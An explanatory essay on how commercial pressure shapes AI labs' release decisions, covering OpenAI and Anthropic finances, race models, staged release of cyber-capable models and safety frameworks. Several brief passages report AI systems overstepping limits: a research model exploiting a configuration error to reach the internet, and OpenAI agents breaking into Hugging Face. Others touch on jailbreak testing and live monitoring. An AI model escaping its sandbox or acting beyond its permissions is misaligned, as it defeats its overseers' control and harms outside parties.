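# Commercial pressure and release decisions at AI labs

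## Who decides to release an AI system, and what pushes them to hurry

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to offer a model or feature to users, and if so when, to whom and with what limits. Developers make these decisions under commercial pressure, meaning any gain they could make by releasing sooner or with fewer limits, such as revenue, market share, funding or a lead over a rival. They have to weigh that gain against the harm the system might do, either through misuse or by acting in ways its makers did not intend. In 2026 the sharpest rivalry was between OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

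### What a company releases, and in what order

The most obvious kind of release is a new model, the trained system that produces the answers. A developer may also add a feature to a public model, as OpenAI did in March 2023 when it let ChatGPT call outside services through plugins. It may change the default model, so that people who never touched a setting get a different one. Or it may give everyone access to something that was limited to selected testers or paying customers. The size of the announcement doesn't reliably indicate the risk, since a familiar model can do new kinds of damage once it can send email or spend money.

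Developers often use staged release, opening access in steps from a small group to everyone, so that faults come to light while few people are exposed to them. In November 2026, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional use and for building into other products. Six days later it began offering ChatGPT users a version of Sol meant for everyday conversation. A gap like that may have nothing to do with safety, since companies also stagger launches because they are short of computing power or want two rounds of publicity.

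AI companies usually work with a model for a long time before the public sees it. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides this period into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, engineers train and test the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what it can reach. During internal deployment, the company's own staff use it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), reported that OpenAI's employees can then give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's internal messages, code and infrastructure. The risk therefore rises before any customer uses the model, and OpenAI relies more heavily on live monitoring to catch data leaks or attempts to get round restrictions. During external deployment, the model is open to the public, so each fault can affect many more people, and some users intend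 harm.

Only the third stage is a release in the ordinary sense, but a model withheld from the public can still cause harm. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model still in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### Who takes part

Product teams build an AI system and are responsible for whether it works, whether customers want it and whether it arrives on time. Safety teams are responsible for knowing what harm it could do through misuse or its own error. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the duties included developing threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), testing for dangerous capabilities and setting risk thresholds. The person would work across research, policy and product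 teams. Because a product manager's success depends on the launch date and a safety manager's on what the tests find, they may need the same time for different work.

Safety teams have a few standard tools. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, so that they find the faults before others do. Their findings inform the choice of safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm, such as usage limits, filters, monitoring, or requiring the user to confirm an action. The developer then reports the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, a document normally published with the model. A safety framework is more general. It is a developer's published set of rules for which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. OpenAI first published its own, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under it, the company commits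 to delaying a model or adding safeguards if it judges the risk unacceptable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a Safety Advisory Group whose recommendations inform a written justification for accepting the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The justification must also cover the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. A Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees material changes to the framework. Executives sit between the advisers and the board and answer for both revenue and the safety record, so they tend to be the ones who handle conflicts between the two.

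Executives in turn answer to a board, and Anthropic's is unusual. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to offer shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator thezvi judged the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and pointed out that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together.

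A duty to balance interests does not specify how much weight each should get. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, as NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026).

### Where the hurry comes from

The most immediate pressure is a rival's launch. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. *Anthropic IPO* (Business Today, 2026) notes that Anthropic still launched Opus 5.5 that month, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Many of Anthropic's large clients had no long-term contract. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first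 half of the year came from customers who paid by usage. Such customers can shift their spending to a better model as soon as one appears.

New models also bring in most of the money. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (2026). A delay would cost somewhat less than that figure suggests, because many of those customers had moved up from an older Claude and would presumably have kept paying for it. But Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, The Indian Express reported in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

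Revenue growth sets expectations that the next launch has to meet. Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it took in $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion the quarter before, and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). (Its much-quoted net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 was mostly an accounting charge, which arose because the company's own rising value made its convertible debts look larger.)

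OpenAI was losing far more money on less revenue. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, put its annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, counting active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent usage. Annualized revenue had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

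The Journal's sources blamed much of OpenAI's slowdown on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, after sales had surged with GPT-6 in September. If they are right, releasing models often is not enough, and each new model has to be visibly better. But Exame dates the release of GPT-6.2 to 17 November, so it can hardly explain a flat October. OpenAI had also postponed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. That delay may also have reduced its sales, though the Journal's sources did not make the connection.

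Computing costs turn slow growth into a serious problem. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue. By the end of September it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, or fifteen years of revenue at November's rate. Anthropic must pay for much of its capacity whether or not customers use it, so its bills continue even in months when it has no product that people want.

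Safety work uses the same supply of computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models takes about 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic said that in a sample week in July it gave safety 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development.

Investors add to the pressure, because stalled sales can weaken a lab's position when it tries to raise money. *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that when Anthropic first filed to list its shares in June, some analysts argued that being first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two enormous AI offerings at once. Anthropic did list first, raising $81 billion in November in the largest public offering ever. OpenAI's latest private financing valued it at $1.25 trillion,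 but only after it had cut both the size of the round and its target valuation. It now hopes to list in 2027.

Even so, both companies could still pay their staff if a launch slipped by a month. Anthropic held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and OpenAI had over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. A delay would instead put at risk their market position and their ability to meet those computing commitments later. Anthropic's founders are also partly insulated from shareholder pressure, because public shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares but cannot outvote the 50.1% voting majority.

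### Commercial reasons to wait

Commercial pressure can also favor caution. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so safety and sales go together, Semafor reported in *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic's customer list gives the argument some support. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A company that has built a model into its operations suffers when a bad release breaks them. Without long contracts, clients can leave after a failure as easily as they can leave for a faster rival.

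Liability is a second reason. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and cited 80 incidents, including the one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No court has yet tested these allegations. Such a suit is costly for a company preparing to sell shares, even if the company eventually wins.

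Governments can also take a product off the market. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. A more careful launch may not have averted them, but the episode showed that government disapproval can hurt a lab's business. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products, and Anthropic warned investors that such scrutiny could delay launches.

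Caution and profit sometimes coincide. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, which guards against misuse and also protects the company's most valuable property. Stricter enforcement of its rules, however, would make the product safer but cost the company sales. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it continues to earn from them while it investigates.

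### September 2026, and what speed can prove

The two sets of motives came into open conflict during one week in September 2026. The Wall Street Journal described that week in an article that the Hindustan Times carried as *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (2026). OpenAI's researchers were celebrating because an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. They had begun the attempt after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded. The same day, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was quitting over fears that the companies were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. By Saturday, the leaders of four of the largest AI companies had agreed that development needed to slow down. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside safety evaluators early access to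 their systems.

The Journal traced the tension back to June. Three days after filing confidentially for a share offering, Anthropic said that it was on a path towards AI that improves itself and that the world needed a way to slow or pause development. OpenAI disclosed its own filing the same day it published a similar essay. Max Tegmark, a safety campaigner, described well-meaning executives as "trapped in this race to the bottom".

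Critics told the Journal that the campaigners exaggerate the risks of a new technology whose benefits, in areas such as drug discovery and productivity, outweigh them. Some dismissed Amodei's earlier warnings about job losses as marketing. President Trump said that those raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen". Some sceptics added that the two companies had financial reasons for waiting to go public, whatever they said about safety. Later events partly support this last point. Anthropic listed within about two months, but OpenAI postponed its listing to 2027, in part to see how the market received Anthropic.

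A quick launch can have an innocent explanation. A developer may ship fast because the new model differs little from one it has already tested, because its tests are automated and ran during training, or because safeguards built for the last product carry over. Opus 5.5 came out soon after GPT-6 Astra, which is good evidence of competition but not evidence that Anthropic skipped a test.

Insiders' worries deserve more weight than a launch date, but they do not settle whether a company skipped a safeguard. In November the news outlet Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at the two companies. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the story, researchers there feared that commercial interests and competition could influence release decisions. Anthropic replied that it was ready to postpone releases even at a commercial loss. Thezvi, who had read the prospectus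 a few weeks earlier, thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Both the fear and the promise concern what a company might do under pressure. To show that a company skipped a safeguard in a particular launch, a critic has to name the safeguard and show that the company's own rules or plans called for it.

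## How delay is weighed against harm

A company with a finished model can nearly always learn more about its faults by testing for another week, but the week costs money and the testers may find nothing. Economists call this a stopping problem, in which the decision-maker continues for as long as the next step gains more than it costs. In a release decision, the gain from another week is the harm that the testing should prevent, and the cost is whatever the company loses by launching a week later.

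### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, each week that a company's product is on the market is worth $20 million. Launching today would carry an expected harm (probability multiplied by size) of $200 million, which could mean a steady run of small losses or a 2% chance of a $10 billion disaster. Each week of testing, with the repairs that follow, removes a fifth of the remaining expected harm.

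| Week of testing | Harm removed | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40m | $160m |
| 2 | $32m | $128m |
| 3 | $25.6m | $102.4m |
| 4 | $20.5m | $81.9m |
| 5 | $16.4m | $65.5m |

The fourth week of testing reduces expected harm by slightly more than the delay costs, and the fifth by less, so the company stops after four weeks. It then launches with $81.9 million of expected harm remaining. This calculation determines when to stop testing, but not whether to launch. If the product would earn less than $81.9 million over its lifetime, a company that counted all the harm would drop it.

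Now suppose a rival is about to launch something similar. Customers who would have waited may sign with the rival instead, so a week's delay now costs $35 million. The first week of testing is still worthwhile, but the second would reduce expected harm by only $32 million. The company stops after one week and launches with $160 million of expected harm, almost twice as much as before, although nothing about the product or the tests has changed.

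Suppose delay still costs $20 million a week, but the company bears only 40% of the harm. The rest falls on users and other people who cannot recover their losses. The first week of testing now saves the company $16 million, which is less than it costs, so the company launches immediately. It would test for at least one week only if it bore more than half the harm, and for the full four weeks only if it bore at least about 98%.

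Weak tests encourage early launches, just as weak liability does. If each week of testing removed only a twentieth of the harm, the first week would save $10 million, and even a company that bore the full cost of the damage would launch immediately. An early launch may therefore reflect poor tests rather than indifference to harm, in which case the company needs better tests more than extra time.

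### How rivals change each other's choices

The example treats the rival's launch as fixed, but in practice the rival is making the same calculation, and each company's haste gives the other more to lose by delaying. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The larger µ is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than on who takes the fewest precautions.

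The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. Gain and loss balance when

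s = µ / (e × n),

and teams take every precaution if µ is at least e × n. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster becomes more likely when teams can see one another's capabilities. In the two-team race at full enmity, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead. This complicates the case for labs being more open about their progress. But secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build, and the finding concerns openness about capability, not about safety precautions.

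In this model, a disaster harms each team as much as it harms anyone else, so competition reduces safety even when no team can shift the damage to outsiders. The assumption that there is one race with one winner is doubtful. A company that releases a chatbot a month late loses sales, but it can win customers back with its next release.

### Splitting the incentive to race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) drops the assumption that the first to arrive takes everything, and tries to measure how much each motive contributes. Gan models three labs racing through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds of commercial leadership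 against a given rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, and slower progress leaves more time for safety research to reduce that danger.

Gan then asks the question of the worked example, with months in place of weeks: how much must another month of delay reduce the danger before a lab will accept it? Gan calls the answer the lab's hurdle, and derives it as

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

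Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, which accounts for getting paid later, κ is the strength of the reward for arriving early, and π is the contested prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three labs and Gan's values for the rest, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, so a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. Under a single rule that set the same pace for all three labs to maximize their joint profit, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month.

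Of that 8.3%, ordinary impatience for revenue accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, much as the hypothetical company bore only 40% of the harm. The remaining 7.5 points come from competition between the labs, which corresponds to the rival's imminent launch in the example.

The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6%. If Gan removes only the contest, the chance falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures for the contest is 65%. The order matters because the motives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger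 gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to that danger.

These figures are all assumed or derived from assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. The 7.5 points are what remained after counting the other motives, which did not explain the assumed speed on their own, so they are not evidence of how competitive the AI market is.

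The breakdown also depends on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. Below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these are for AI risk in general, not for a race at full speed. The breakdown is of little use to someone who thinks those estimates are about right.

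Gan's results on restraint are more useful for release decisions, though the exact figures are no more certain. When one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding every lab would bring.

Extra safety work also reduces risk less than one might hope. When Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5% of computing power to 25%, the labs respond by putting more into capability as well, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. In the worked example, better safeguards would similarly weaken the company's reason to test. If they halved the expected harm to $100 million before testing began, the first week of testing would save no more than it cost, and the company might as well launch at once.

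Gan's model leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers along the way and assumes that each lab sets its pace once and keeps to it. It is therefore a better guide to how fast labs develop AI systems than to exactly when they release them.

### What people did in a simulated race

Both models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how real people play in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one competitor. In every round, the player chose either Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

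Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance: players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%, about a third of a standard deviation higher.

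Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high after the rival had just done so, depending on which other factors the analysis included. In the type of analysis they had registered beforehand, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size depends a good deal on the statistical model.

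The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, being behind made a player more likely to choose Unsafe, but the estimate was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The effect did not hold for players who had just played Unsafe themselves.

In the experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to what people did. This is a reason to doubt that players in a race respond smoothly to the size of the danger, as the stopping rule requires. However, the experiment had no group without a competitor, so it cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking. Participants also could not harm a third party, which is the main worry about real AI releases.

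### Giving defenders a head start

With staged release, a developer also chooses who gets a model first. That choice matters most for models that are good at finding software flaws, because the same skill helps defenders repair flaws and attackers exploit them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that can give defenders a new model before attackers get it.

In their model, an attacker has less to do than a defender. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, which takes about nine weeks according to the industry data they used. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the shipped patch, and write an exploit. Today's models do this quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for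 a known flaw in the core of Windows.

If attackers and defenders get a better AI model on the same day, both speed up, but users install patches no faster than before. When Landolt and colleagues moved both sides from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Claude Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender was hardly better off. Giving the defender a head start brought the frequency back to 0.27. In their model, protection therefore depends on the defender's lead over the attacker rather than on the quality of the AI they share.

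Early access for defenders beat public release in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which model replaced which. It won most often when Mythos Preview replaced Claude Opus 4.6, the upgrade that improved attacking skills the most. For that upgrade, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and 12 weeks with one. The best head start gets shorter as the losses from delay grow.

The case for some head start is much stronger than the case for any particular length. The researchers took their estimates of the models' abilities from a panel of five AI "experts", all played by the same OpenAI model. They had no data on the cost of delay, so they picked a value within the range where the answer was neither zero nor the maximum. They also left out rival labs. If another company released an equally capable model in the sixth week, attackers would have it and the head start would end.

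Anthropic had already tried something similar. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would not offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free usage. The independent developer Willison accepted the reasoning the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

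On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. That was a shorter head start than either of the two that came out best in the simulations. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. Mythos 5, the version without those filters, went only to the vetted partners, whose number had grown to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Axios noted that OpenAI restricts its own most capable hacking models in much the same way. So Anthropic ended the delay for most uses while trying to keep the defenders' lead in hacking, the one area where it mattered.

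Whether that works depends on the filters. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the filters in general. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. By the logic of the stopping problem, if tests are still finding weaknesses at launch, another week of testing would probably have had some value, though not necessarily enough to justify the delay.

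Three days after the launch, US export restrictions took both models off the market. The restrictions applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

### Paying with something other than time

Anthropic met its nine-week timetable partly by making Fable 5 less useful. It wanted to release the model quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", so it set the filters to catch some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions on average. Biologists and chemists were affected much more, because the older model answered most requests in their fields. A company in a hurry can therefore launch early with crude safeguards and refine them later, rather than choosing only between testing and launching.

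Outsiders can rarely see how much performance a lab gives up for a safeguard, but the Chinese lab Moonshot provided one figure. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

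The comparison measures how much the safeguard lowers the model's test score, not how it affects sales or how many attacks it prevents. A model that scores 81% is still a capable hacking tool, and the 9.5-point drop applies to security professionals as well as criminals. But a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has fewer alternatives because anyone can run the model without the developer's filters. The developer therefore has to make its main safety choices before release.

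### Objections to the arithmetic

The most damaging objection is that nobody knows the expected harm. In the worked example, halving the initial figure to $100 million gives the company no reason to test, while doubling it to $400 million justifies seven weeks of testing. Real estimates are uncertain by much more than a factor of two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so two experts could give the same answer with very different events in mind. The paper describes its figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

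A company can't avoid estimating the harm, since launching on a given day implies some view of it. But an executive under pressure can choose a number that justifies almost any date. The stopping rule is more useful for judging whether a change should lengthen or shorten testing than for choosing a launch date. Under this rule, a rival's approaching launch shortens testing whether the expected harm is $200 million or $2 billion, unless the harm is so large or so small that the extra cost of delay makes no difference.

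Delay also withholds benefits, some of which never appear in the company's accounts. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had helped its own scientists speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. If users of the hypothetical product gained $15 million a week beyond what they paid for it, the full cost of delay would be $35 million a week, and one week of testing would be enough even if the company bore all the harm.

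However, the $20 million a week may also overstate what delay costs society. Much of what a company loses by waiting is business that goes to a competitor, and if the competitor's product is about as good, society loses little. Whether the figure is too low or too high depends on whether the product does something that no other product can. Gan counts neither the benefits to customers nor the harm to people outside the labs, so the 69-month pace is not an estimate of what would be best for society.

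A third group of critics holds that reputation already rewards safety. In the example, a company that loses customers after an accident bears more of the harm, and it starts to test once its share passes one half. This is plausible for failures that customers notice and can trace to one supplier, such as an agent that deletes a client's files. It is much less plausible for a cyberattack on a hospital by someone who used one of several similar models, because the hospital may never learn which one. Saeri and colleagues' panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Reputation makes developers bear more of the harm only when the people who were hurt, or those who hear about it, can take their business elsewhere.

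### Slowing down together

In September 2026, the leaders of four of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown. The attraction is that if all of them wait, they could have more time for testing without changing their relative positions. For example, if a rival's launch cuts testing from four weeks to one, an agreement between the two companies to wait could restore the other three weeks. A company that waits alone, as OpenAI did when it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, risks losing customers to a competitor.

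An agreement among AI labs to slow down can look like a conspiracy under competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Speaking separately in favour of caution is different from agreeing on launch dates, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 that same month. But the underlying worry is reasonable. Customers benefit when companies hurry to outdo each other, and rivals who agree to slow down could save money and keep prices up while claiming to act for safety.

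In Gan's model, the coordinated pace maximises the labs' joint profits, which is also what a cartel would aim for. That pace is safer in the model because a catastrophe would destroy those profits. If the harm fell mainly on outsiders, labs coordinating for profit would have much less reason to be careful. Gan suggests that the law should treat agreements on the pace of research and on safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Labs might also cheat, since one that secretly sped up while the others waited would gain as much as ever.

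Anthropic's Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, then put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what the existing law allows.

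Guidance would probably be easiest to write for shared testing standards, which leave each company free to launch as soon as it meets them. In Gan's model, though, such commitments do little to slow development. The voluntary White House accord of late September, for example, sets no limit on how fast labs develop. An agreement to wait would do more to slow the race, but it is also the kind that looks most like a restraint of trade.

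## Setting the safety bar, and who can block a launch

Even if AI companies cannot agree to wait for one another, each can decide in advance what standards a model must meet before launch. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended that they set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards are missing.

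Suppose a company decides in January to launch a model only if testers get past its safeguards in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. A strict limit seems to have little downside then, because nobody knows which model will fail or what a rival will be selling by June. In June, a week before the launch, testers succeed in 3 out of 100 attempts. A product manager can still argue that 3 is close enough, but must now persuade colleagues to break a rule they all agreed to. If the company had set no figure, they would be debating what counts as safe while customers waited for the product.

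A safety bar set early can still fail to constrain a release. The company can rewrite it, overrule the people who apply it, decide that a product falls outside its scope, or word it so loosely that almost any result passes. It may also build a model so capable that the company has not yet written rules for it.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A feature that exposed some users' email would fall far below that threshold, so OpenAI would have to judge it by other rules.

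The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas of capability. A High model makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model could create an unprecedented one.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human intervention |
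| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

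Before releasing a model rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In biology and cybersecurity, these must guard against theft of the model and against users getting dangerous help from it. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is tighter security.

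If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text did not specify them, but OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had worked out which safeguards would be sufficient.

The decision starts with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask human experts to study it more deeply. A Safeguards Report then describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, further tests or stronger protection.

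This procedure makes it hard to launch a dangerous model without anyone noticing. However, the group weighs test scores alongside other evidence, and "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold, so its members could become more lenient over time without changing the framework's wording. They also have instructions to make their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless delays, but it favours launching when the evidence is unclear.

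### The rival clause

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

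The argument for the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm when the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that writes working cyberattacks, refusing to answer similar questions in ChatGPT may only inconvenience honest users. The clause's conditions also stop OpenAI from invoking it on the basis of a rumour about a competitor.

But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met those conditions, and its safeguards could be stronger than a careless rival's and still be inadequate. Several companies with similar clauses could each loosen their safeguards a little in response to the others, and each might honestly conclude that its own change added little to the total risk.

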